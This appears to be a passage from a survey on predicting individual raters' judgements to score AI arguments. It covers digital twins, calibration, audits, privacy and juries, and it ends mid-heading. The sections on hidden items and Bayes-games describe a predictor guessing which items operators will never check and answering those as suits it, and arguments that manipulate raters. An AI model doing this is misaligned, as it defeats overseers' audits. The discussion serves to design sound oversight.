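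Most of the demographic questions were unnecessary. A model given only race, social media use and the annotator's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as the model given full demographics. Some single facts, such as gender, raised the error to 1.0, which is worse than giving no information. A well-trained model could ignore a useless fact, so chance differences in training may explain some of the smaller gaps in the table. The error also varied widely between groups. It was 0.37 for conservatives and 1.24 for liberals.

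Demographics were less useful in the wider comparison by Sorensen and colleagues, which covered six datasets of opinions, moral judgements, toxicity ratings and chatbot preferences. They generally added little usable information, except in a survey of American political opinions, where knowing someone's politics helped a lot. A description seems to help when it is closely related to the question, as with the annotators' opinions about toxic comments. For a step about divisibility, the nearest equivalent would be whether rater 17 has studied number theory, but people did not check arguments in any of these experiments.

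### Past ratings and written profiles

The best evidence of how someone will rate things is usually how they have rated similar things before. On Sorensen and colleagues' four larger datasets, a model given a person's past ratings predicted their other ratings significantly better than one given no information about them, and past ratings held more usable information than any other description the team compared.

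Lists of ratings are long and hard for people to interpret, so the team also tried compressing them. A language model, the encoder, turns some of a person's ratings into a value profile, which is a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, takes the profile and a new item and returns a probability for each possible answer. The team trained only the decoder, using log loss on ratings that the encoder had not seen. The decoder gets information about the person's past ratings only through the profile, so comparing its loss with the loss when predicting from the ratings themselves shows how much information the profile discards.

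Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the usable information on all four large datasets. Smaller encoders did worse, and on one dataset of toxicity ratings their profiles gave no significant improvement. The decoder also responded sensibly to the profiles. When asked whether it was moral to choose not to get a vaccine, it gave "immoral" a 94% chance for a profile that put the collective good first, and "moral" a 92% chance for one that emphasised individual liberty. Across the six datasets, another model could match profiles to predictions 80–96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

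In one of the four large datasets, each "rater" is a value, right or duty that might be relevant to a moral question, rather than a person. This favours a method that describes people by their values. The other three contain real annotators, and in two of them people fell into surprisingly few types. Two profiles, with each person assigned to the one that fitted better, kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% of it about political opinions. Eight profiles did roughly as well as a separate one for each person. Raters in the other two large datasets did not fall into types so neatly.

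If checking arguments were like rating toxicity, a handful of types would replace most of the individual files, and a few ratings would be enough to assign a new rater to a type. But a type could also hide the person an overseer is looking for. Suppose one rater in fifty reliably notices a certain kind of error. Grouping that rater with otherwise similar people would barely increase the average log loss, but the predictor would miss that rater's objections.

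### Examples with reasons attached

A language model can also use a rater's past judgements from its prompt, without being trained on them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,200 judgements by 32 professional annotators. For each judgement, the annotator read a conversation and two possible chatbot replies, then chose the more helpful reply in one task or the more harmless reply in the other. They could also answer "neutral". Each annotator made 100 judgements per task, of which 40 formed a pool of examples and 60 were for testing. The prompt showed some of the annotator's examples and then a new pair of replies. The model predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and then, if so, which reply they would prefer.

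Each example contained an annotator's judgement, either alone or with a log of their mouse movements, clicks and pauses, their reasons, or both. The team collected the reasons by replaying each annotator's session to them afterwards and recording them talking through it. Combining these four forms with four numbers of examples (one, two, four or eight) and four language models gave 64 versions of the predictor. The table averages results over the models and, where the predictor was given examples, over the number of examples.

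| What the model had | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, choosing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgements, interface log and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The predictor did better when it was given reasons, but interface logs made its predictions worse. It is hard to tell from a log of raw events why someone hesitated, though a summary such as "reread the second reply twice" might be more useful. The team recommends using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons. This version scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model with no examples. The team chose it using the same test judgements that produced these scores, so its lead would probably be smaller on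 fresh data.

To test whether the model was learning about the individual or just the task, He and colleagues replaced each annotator's examples with examples from other annotators. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so learning about the individual helped, but only slightly. Always guessing each annotator's most frequent answer did about as well as the predictor on both tasks.

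Roughly a fifth of the judgements differed from the majority verdict on the item. In these cases, the predictor gave the annotator's actual answer 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. That is barely better than choosing at random among three answers, which would score 33%, though the team points out that always predicting the majority verdict would score zero. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict throughout, as were those who often answered "neutral" on helpfulness.

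A method that predicts best for raters who agree with everyone else is of limited use for finding the raters who would object. However, an objection based on knowing some number theory could be easier to predict than an unusual taste in chatbot replies.

Reasons also take the most time to collect. Annotators took just under a minute to make a judgement, and logging their use of the interface added no time, but talking through the decision took about another five minutes. At that rate, one rater needs about four hours to produce a pool of 40 examples. The annotators gave their reasons after deciding, and He and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts may partly be rationalisations. That matters less for prediction than it would for psychology, since even an inaccurate account of one decision can help to predict the next.

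### Interviews and digital twins

An interview can cover far more than a set of ratings, and a model can use the same transcript to predict answers on many subjects. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on social issues and improvised follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test and some games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

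The simulation needs no training. Each prompt contains information about one participant, an instruction to imitate them, and up to four survey questions. The team left the questions being predicted out of the survey answers in the prompt, and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
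| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic description was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview gained nine points, and adding the survey answers instead gained nearly as much. Using both helped further, because each covered things the other missed.

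Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on interviews, survey answers and other participants' answers to the same questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they did the same with only demographics, it reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on having a detailed description to learn from. Overseers could not always repeat this, because it requires other people to have answered the question that the model is predicting. A scoring function would often be used on a proof step that a policy has only just written, which nobody has judged yet.

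The model looks up some answers directly in the transcript. Interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to report having a supervisor at work. This explains why the content of the transcript matters more than its style. Replacing transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered it only to 67.1%, which suggests that much shorter interviews might be enough. However, a 24-minute interview would probably cover fewer topics than random extracts of the same total length from a two-hour one.

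It also means that the interview has to cover the right topics. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting answers about exercise. In their data, richer information improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of choices in the money games. For those choices, demographics gave an average error of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, the interview and survey together gave 0.29, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People's descriptions of themselves may also be little help in predicting whether they will notice an error in a proof, in which case an hour of watching rater 17 check proofs would be more useful than a two-hour interview about their life.

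Researchers often call this kind of model of a real individual a digital twin, and reports of how well twins work vary widely. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites accuracy of about 72% for Twin-2K-500, a project that surveyed 2,058 Americans on over 500 questions. The accuracy is 88% when normalised by participants' agreement with themselves. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that, across a large collection of tests, twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with people's real answers and were only modestly more accurate than those of the same language model with no personal information.

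Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. If 90% of people would say yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone is 90% accurate but doesn't identify the other 10%, so it gets no credit when scored by correlation across people. Normalising accuracy makes this problem harder to see. On Park's survey questions, predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a normalised accuracy of 75%, so the interview simulation's 87% is further from a perfect copy of the person than it sounds.

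Park's team has evidence that richer personas sometimes make simulated answers more faithful to the individual, at least on survey questions, contrary to the stronger claim in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) that they don't. With only demographics, the simulated answers matched those of a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the first figure fell to 64% and the second rose to 73%.

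The interviews were fairly cheap, at $60 per participant including the first round of surveys and experiments. Better questions might make them cheaper. An untested proposal, *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, would train a language model on a large set of personality-test answers labelled by respondent, then measure how much each answer raises the probability the model assigns to the right person. A search would find the sequences of questions that identify people fastest, and further training would teach the model to interview that way. According to the proposal, this approach probably would not extend to abilities such as mathematics, where it is unclear what would correspond to a personality.

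### Privacy and consent

Information that helps to predict a person also helps to identify them, and the interview proposal measures its success by identification. Picking one person out of Park's 1,052 takes only about 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining candidates.

Leaving out names and identity numbers protects raters less than it seems to. Fleisig's dataset came without identity numbers, so the team made some by treating each distinct set of demographic and survey answers as one person. Fewer than 9% of those sets belonged to more than one annotator, so anyone who knew an annotator's answers could usually have found their ratings of offensive comments. If raters were asked only the three most useful questions, more of them would share the same answers, but predictions would be somewhat less accurate than with all the information.

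Ratings can reveal traits that raters did not disclose. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped people by value profile on the political survey, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder's input did not include how people described their politics. A plain-language profile at least lets the person read what the system inferred and object to it. The team suggests letting people edit their profiles. This suits a chatbot that serves them, but it could make a rater predictor less accurate, because people may describe the rater they would like to be. A project could let raters correct false statements and then check whether the corrected profile lowers the log loss on their real answers.

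Consent given for one purpose may not cover another. Park's participants agreed only to academic research, so a company could not use their interviews to oversee its AI systems. Three members of Park's team have since co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, but according to the paper, the interviews and simulations have not been and will not be used commercially. *Synthetic Personalities* points to existing data, including market research panels and companies' loyalty programme records. These contain hundreds of answers per person at no extra cost, but people who joined a loyalty programme probably did not expect a model to answer new questions in their place.

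A professional rater would at least know what the job was. He and colleagues told their annotators that taking part was voluntary, that they could withdraw at any time, and that the team would keep the recordings confidential. But the annotators belonged to an in-house team, and it can be harder to refuse an employer's request. An oversight project would also need Rater 17's permission to have a program give verdicts on their behalf, perhaps millions of times, on material they will never see and for years after they have left.

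The design affects how easily rater 17 could change their mind about being imitated. If the file is a set of examples or a profile in a prompt, the project can delete it and the predictor stops imitating rater 17 at once. Deleting a separate head or a personal correction is almost as simple. But the shared weights in those designs were also trained on rater 17's answers, as were the weights of a decoder or a fine-tuned model. Removing the influence of those answers properly could mean retraining the model without them.

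## Testing whether the predictor matches its raters

A project can test a trained predictor by asking it and the rater who agreed to be imitated the same questions, then comparing their answers. A good result is more informative the more closely the test items resemble those the predictor will be used on. It makes sense to start with conditions close to training and move away from them, since the point where accuracy drops shows what the predictor has not learned.

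### New items, new raters and later dates

The easiest test is to withhold some of each rater's answers during training, then check whether the predictor gives the same answers. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) did this on 29 rating tasks in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. Three language models rated every item, and a small table of weights converted each model's rating into a prediction of the human evaluator's rating. They fitted the table on up to 100 items and tested it on up to 300 others. The models' ratings needed correcting because they were often too generous. In one medical task, a nurse often answered "not medical" where the models answered "non-serious", and the correction raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%. On four of the six tasks with several raters, all three corrected models matched people's ratings more often than other people did.

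Higher agreement after correction doesn't show that a predictor has learned anything about an individual. When rating the fluency of summaries, the three models agreed with people 3–5% of the time before correction and within one percentage point of 80% afterwards. The correction was probably turning nearly every rating into the most common human answer, since such different models would otherwise be unlikely to reach the same accuracy.

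A predictor that returns the group average can look just as good. Testers can detect this by asking for rater 17's answers while supplying rater 3's file, as He and colleagues did when they swapped annotators' examples. If the predictions hardly change, the predictor isn't using the file. Testers should also report accuracy separately for items on which raters disagree, because the group average can't match every rater on those items.

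A harder test holds out entire raters, as Sorensen and colleagues did, so that the predictor has only a new rater's file to go on. The predictor may fail here by stereotyping. Suppose 20 new raters have studied number theory, and 14 of them would reject the false step about divisibility by 24. A predictor that gives each of the 20 a 70% chance of rejecting it is right about the group but can't identify the six who would let the step through. Testers can check for this by pairing raters who have similar backgrounds but gave different answers. A stereotyping predictor will do no better than chance at picking which one objected.

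Testers should also retest the same raters after a few weeks or months. If the predictor's accuracy has dropped, either the raters have changed or the new items are harder, and repeating some old items helps to show which. If rater 17 now answers the old items differently, and by more than their usual inconsistency, the predictor needs fresh data.

The test closest to real use checks the predictor on steps written by the policy being trained. These steps may differ from human-written ones in style, length and the kinds of mistakes they contain, and they keep changing as the policy learns. Training can also push the policy towards steps that the predictor misjudges, so a good result on earlier steps may no longer hold.

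### Tests for replacing annotators

Researchers have developed formal tests for deciding when a language model can take over from human annotators. In the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed, at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and asks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with everyone else. A tie counts for both. If the model does at least as well on a share ρᶠ of the items and the person does at least as well on a share ρʰ, the model beats that person when the data show with statistical confidence that

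ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

Here ε allows for the model being cheaper than human raters. The model passes if it beats at least half the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with several human labels each, swaps one label per item for the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if there is enough evidence that the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each model raised this to 95, although trying five methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

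Both tests measure whether a model can stand in for a typical member of the group, so a good predictor of a specific rater could fail them. Of the ten raters, eight accept the step about 24 and two object. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with the remaining raters as often as each of the eight does, and more often than either objector. A model that perfectly copies an objector agrees with them less often than any of the eight. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group, and they suggest running the test separately within groups. Calderon and colleagues offer versions of their test for a single expert and for minority opinions.

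Studies sometimes use fewer samples than recommended. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) had a language model label regions of another model's internal activity and supported this with the alternative annotator test, using only 29 samples for one of its tasks. Even with a perfect match on 29 random items, the true mismatch rate could plausibly be nearly 10%.

It also matters which people the predictor is compared with. Non-experts would be a poor comparison for a predictor meant to reproduce the objections of someone who knows number theory. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that a model with a simple marking guide graded as accurately as a small pilot group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. They still advise checking automated graders against experts in the field before using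 them.

### Measuring calibration

If a scoring function passes every step with a forecast of 90% or more, those forecasts need to come true at least 90% of the time. To check, testers sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share that came true. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average forecast in bin b|

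Suppose a predictor makes 100 forecasts of 95%, of which 80 come true, and 100 forecasts of 60%, of which 60 come true. Its average calibration error is 7.5 points, but the error is 15 points for the forecasts of 95%, which are the only ones high enough to let a step pass. Testers should therefore report the calibration error separately for the bins above the threshold.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how well language models' confidence matches how often people agree with them. When choosing between two chatbot responses, GPT-4-turbo matched the human preference 72% of the time, with a calibration error of 22 points. The models were generally overconfident, and if all of GPT-4-turbo's error was in that direction, its average confidence was about 94%. Asking it to state its confidence helped very little. The much smaller Mistral-7B matched the human preference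 62% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 points, or 41 when it stated its confidence.

Simulated Annotators is meant to reduce a model's calibration error. It shows the model five preferences from one annotator, asks for a judgement, repeats this with four other annotators, and averages the resulting probabilities. This cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 22 points to 9.5, but giving the examples random labels also cut it, to 11.3. On a second dataset, which compared summaries, the error fell from 19.6 points to 3.9 with real labels and 7.9 with random ones. Most of the improvement evidently came from averaging over varied prompts, and a smaller part from information about real people.

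Good calibration doesn't show that a predictor can tell raters apart, since the pooled forecast of 80% for the step about 24 is perfectly calibrated. Calibration over all raters can also hide errors that cancel, such as overconfidence about rater 17 and underconfidence about rater 3. Checking each rater separately takes a lot of data, because 100 forecasts about rater 17 that are correctly set at 95% can easily produce anywhere from one to nine misses.

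If rater 17 makes a mistake on one answer in ten, the noise ceiling limits calibrated forecasts of their next answer to at most 90%. A scoring function that required 95% would then never pass a step based on rater 17's predicted judgement, unless the predictor was forecasting their settled answer rather than their next one.

### Abstaining when unsure

Barstad's later, unfinished draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, allows predictors to be uncertain or to give no prediction, as long as they are not overconfident or biased. Declining to predict is called abstention, and coverage is the share of items on which the predictor gives a prediction. Raising the confidence threshold for giving a prediction usually makes the remaining predictions more reliable but lowers coverage.

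Jung and colleagues set the threshold using a calibration set, typically 500 items with human answers. Starting from a very strict threshold, their procedure counts how often the model disagreed with people among the items it would have answered. It then works out the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count. If this is below the target, the procedure relaxes the threshold slightly and tries again, and it stops before the limit goes above the target. The result is a guarantee of the form

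P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. The guarantee can fail if the calibration set is unluckily unrepresentative, and the team set the chance of this at no more than 10%.

The procedure was tested 1,000 times on comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. In the full version, cheaper models judged the comparisons they could and passed the rest to GPT-4-turbo.

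| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo answers when at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo with a threshold fitted without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full procedure | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Fitting a threshold without allowing for chance gave almost the same coverage as the full procedure but missed the agreement target more than half the time. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, raising the target from 80% to 85% reduced coverage from 78% to 61%.

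The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration items. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by calibrating on responses from one set of chatbots and testing on responses from another. The procedure still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for predictors that have to judge a new policy, but the chatbots had not been trained to score well with the judge.

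Another limitation is that "people" here means the majority of annotators, or a single annotator where there was only one label. The model tended to abstain on comparisons that people found contentious. On average, 81.5% of annotators backed the majority choice on these, compared with 90.2% on the comparisons it judged. In oversight, contested steps may be the ones where someone wants to know what rater 17 thinks. The same procedure would work with rater 17's own answers, but a calibration set of 500 would take 250 hours at half an hour per answer.

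*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to judgements with more than two possible answers. Its method first narrows down the options, then picks one only when the model is confident enough.

Long arguments need very high coverage. If a predictor answers 98% of steps and its abstentions are independent, it will answer every step of a forty-step proof only 45% of the time. Rater 17 could manage the missing steps, since there would be an average of less than one per proof. At 56% coverage, rater 17 would have to judge about 18 of the 40 steps.

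### How many predictions to check

An audit estimates how often a predictor is wrong by checking a random sample of its predictions against the real rater. The auditor should draw the sample after the predictor has answered, and the rater should not see the predictions. Suppose rater 17 answers 300 sampled questions and every answer matches the predicted one. If the true mismatch rate were *p*, a clean result would have probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

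p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the audit gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the mismatch rate. A handy approximation is to divide three by the sample size. One mismatch in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

At half an hour per answer, the audit takes 150 hours. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean checks, or 1,500 hours. A mismatch rate of 1% may be too high for long arguments, since a third of forty-step proofs would then contain at least one wrong prediction if the errors were independent. An audit spread over many raters also gives only a loose bound for each of them. If the 300 checks cover 30 people, ten each, and find no mismatches, the mismatch rate for any one person could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

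Few real audits would be this clean. If rater 17 slips on 10% of questions, even a perfect predictor of their settled answers will mismatch on about 30 of 300 questions. The upper bound is then about 13%, and the count alone doesn't show how many mismatches came from slips. Asking rater 17 those questions again would help identify the slips.

The bound applies only to the mix of items sampled. Suppose one step in a thousand uses a rhetorical trick that always defeats the predictor. A random sample of 300 steps has a 74% chance of containing no such step, and auditors will be right to report a low error rate. But if the policy later uses the trick in every proof, the old bound no longer applies. Auditors can take separate samples from different subjects, styles of argument and levels of confidence, but they need a few hundred checks in each category to get a bound near 1%.

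### Items that operators do not want to show

Operators most need to know whether the predictor is accurate on the arguments they hide for fear of manipulation, but an audit can't cover those arguments. Barstad's draft calls this "a bit of a conundrum", and its addendum on obtaining accurate predictors safely has only a title.

He suggests reducing the risk by starting with arguments written by humans, then moving on to AI-written items that seem harmless, such as plain mathematics. Reviewers could also work for a limited period without internet access or detailed communication with the people running the AI system, so that manipulating them would achieve little. Splitting arguments into steps would also help, because a reviewer might judge one step in 3 to 30 minutes, whereas a whole proof could take years.

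These precautions let operators test more items, but the tested items are still not a random sample of all items. If operators show people only the 95% of items that look safe, even a perfect audit does not measure the predictor's accuracy on the other 5%. The predictor might be wrong about all of those, and the overall error rate could then be 5% rather than 1%. Operators also cannot assume that the hidden items resemble the rest, because they hid them on the suspicion that they were different.

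### Bayes-games

Barstad also proposes a more ambitious method called Bayes-games, though he reports no tests of it. AI systems compete to predict the results of experiments, including how particular people will answer questions. They place bets that reflect their confidence, and an opponent can bet against any prediction that looks wrong or overconfident. This gives each system a reason to search for its rival's mistakes, which could help when bad predictions are rare and hard for humans to find.

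Barstad does not specify how many points a bet should win, but the log loss used in training gives one workable rule. Suppose predictor A gives a 95% chance that rater 17 accepts a step, and predictor B gives 80%. If rater 17 accepts the step, A wins log₂(0.95/0.80), or about 0.25 points, from B. If rater 17 rejects it, B wins log₂(0.20/0.05), or 2 points, from A. A gains points on average only if rater 17 accepts more than about 89% of such steps, so a predictor does worse on average if it overstates its certainty.

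A bet is settled only when someone asks the rater, so betting alone gives the predictor no reason to be accurate about items that nobody will see. Barstad imagines a critic pointing out that a predictor could guess which items these are, and Barstad concedes that it might do so with high confidence. For example, it might predict that operators would never show a rater an item containing an elaborate emotional appeal. It could then give whatever answer suited it on such items and remain accurate on all the others.

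His main remedy is to reward shorter programs as well as accurate ones. He imagines a competition to write a function for the area of a square, in which the judges test only sides between 3.2 and 4.77. A dishonest contestant wants the function to return 43 for a side of 10, where the right answer is 100. With an exception for that input, the program would still pass every test, but it would be longer than an honest one, so the contestant would lose to competent opponents competing on length.

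The argument is weaker for predicting people. Multiplying a side by itself takes one short line, so adding an exception makes the program much longer. A program that can predict rater 17 might be enormous, and a rule such as "if this looks too dangerous to show anyone, predict yes" could be a tiny part of it. The shorter program may also be the inaccurate one. Suppose rater 17 judges ordinary steps carefully but would accept anything accompanied by a certain kind of flattery. An accurate program needs an exception for that flattery, but if nobody tests flattering steps, the length penalty favours a program without it. Barstad accepts that minimising length does not always work and can make a program fit the tested cases too closely.

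He suggests that operators could tell the competitors that a wider range of items might be tested than really will be. They could also run games with an unusually narrow range and see whether the predictions change, which would suggest that the programs depend too much on what gets tested. For example, they might exclude geometry from one game, then ask raters about geometry to see how well the predictors had extrapolated. This would be useful practice at predicting outside the tested range, but results on harmless geometry may not show how well the predictors would handle material designed to manipulate.

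In another version, competitors might have to predict more for each experiment, such as reviewers' eye movements or brain scans as well as their answers, and state how these relate to each other. Opponents could then look for contradictions. False predictions would be harder to keep consistent, but all these measurements still come from people who have seen the item.

### When predictors agree

Barstad also suggests building several predictors on different principles and trusting an answer only when they all agree. This works on hidden items because comparing predictions doesn't require a human to see the items. It helps less if the predictors make the same mistakes.

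Suppose two predictors are each wrong about rater 17's yes-or-no verdict on 5% of steps. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of steps, and about 0.3% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. But if the second predictor is also wrong on half the steps the first gets wrong, about 2.6% of the agreed verdicts are wrong. Requiring agreement then cuts the error rate roughly in half, rather than by a factor of 18.

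*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on large collections of test results and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. No public statement connects the two models, so operators may find it hard to tell whether their predictors are built differently. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. As predictors improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but checking whether they agree may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

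An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would typically have chosen the most popular wrong answer to a question. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, in which case the models were right, but that is unlikely to explain all the agreement.

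When a question has two possible answers, two predictors that are both wrong always agree, so the important figure is how often they are wrong on the same item. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often two models are wrong together and whether they give the same wrong answer. It runs each model five times on a question and compares every run of one model with every run of the other. Suppose model A answers wrongly in three runs and model B in two, always with the same wrong answer. Of the 25 pairings, six have both models wrong and 19 have at least one wrong, so the measure is 6/19, or about 32%. Over many questions, a high value means the models often fail together, so neither is a good check on the other.

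These studies used questions with known correct answers and did not ask models to predict individual people. Operators could measure the errors that rater predictors share by auditing only items on which the predictors agree, as long as those items are safe to show. On hidden items, disagreement would still be a useful warning, because if two predictors give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Agreement would be much weaker evidence, because predictors with different designs may still have learned about rater 17 from the same answers to harmless questions. If none of those answers shows how rater 17 responds to manipulation, every predictor could confidently predict that rater 17 would think carefully and say no, when the real rater would have been talked into saying yes.

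## Turning predicted judgements into a score

A predictor gives probabilities for one rater's answer to one question, but training a policy requires a single score for each output. Even if every prediction is accurate, someone has to decide whose answers count, how to combine conflicting answers, and how to turn verdicts on single steps into a verdict on a whole argument. Researchers have built systems that combine a panel's predicted judgements of one short text. For long arguments there are only proposals, and Barstad's is the most detailed.

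### Juries of predicted raters

A standard classifier for toxic comments learns from the majority label, so whichever group supplied most of the annotators decides what counts as toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose who decides. It uses 0-to-4 toxicity ratings of 107,620 comments from 17,280 annotators, which Fleisig and colleagues also used later. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagreed 36% of the time.

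The operator describes who should sit in each of twelve jury seats, for instance by race, gender or politics. For a new comment, the system draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve ratings. It repeats this with many juries that fit the same descriptions and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. A few badly predicted jurors hardly change the median, but an error that affects most jurors shifts it. The spread between juries shows how much the verdict depends on which annotators were drawn. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

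Suppose everyone who has studied number theory would reject the false step about divisibility by 24, and everyone else would accept it. If a fifth of raters have studied it, a random jury of twelve will usually contain two or three of them and accept the step by a wide margin. Under majority vote, the operator would have to give these raters seven of the twelve seats to reverse the verdict. The operator could also make the jury depend on the item, as Gordon and colleagues suggest, and reserve those seats whenever a step mentions divisibility.

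The predictor's error for a single annotator was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. To test whole juries, the team took 550 comments that ten people had rated and compared the average predicted rating with the average real one. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier on ordinary averaged labels. If the ten individual errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the error from 0.61 to about 0.19, so the predictor was probably wrong about several jurors in the same direction.

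The team also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found in the dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. That figure combines the effect of choosing different people with the effect of using a different model, and it doesn't measure which verdicts were better. Choosing a jury to judge toxicity is partly a question of fair representation, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, whereas choosing one to judge a proof step is mostly a question of competence.

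### A simulated election

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses predicted judgements to choose a statement that a group can endorse (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short paragraph giving their opinion. A language model drafts candidate group statements. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls this a simulated election.

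The voting rule is the Schulze method. For every pair of statements, it counts how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of wins, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-identical statements do not split the vote, which the Schulze method provides. If everyone instead named one favourite, three people who like three almost identical statements might each name a different one, and a fourth statement with two supporters would win.

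The simulated election only produces a shortlist. The system runs it four times, and each run picks one winner from 16 drafts. The real participants then rank the four winners, and the Schulze method uses their rankings to choose one. Afterwards the participants write criticisms, the model drafts revised statements, and the same process selects one of them.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, with a bonus for winning. These mediators had some training but were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. Members' views also moved closer together. In one set, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%, whereas groups whose members only read each other's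 opinions did not converge.

These results are weak evidence of how accurate the predicted rankings were, because real votes could correct a bad shortlist. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from an earlier version of the system. Participants preferred its statements to those of a similar fine-tuned model that did not rank its drafts by predicted agreement, so the predictions were evidently good enough to help. But the conditions were favourable, because the predictor had each person's written opinion on the question under discussion. A scoring function would often need to predict how rater 17 would judge a step they have never considered.

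*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them directly. It still takes up a lot of their time. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that participants in systems like the Habermas Machine must read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If AI representatives also ranked the final statements, predicted votes would decide the outcome with no real vote to correct them. Most of the oversight proposals would likewise use predicted judgements with no real ones to correct them.

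### How the rule changes the winner

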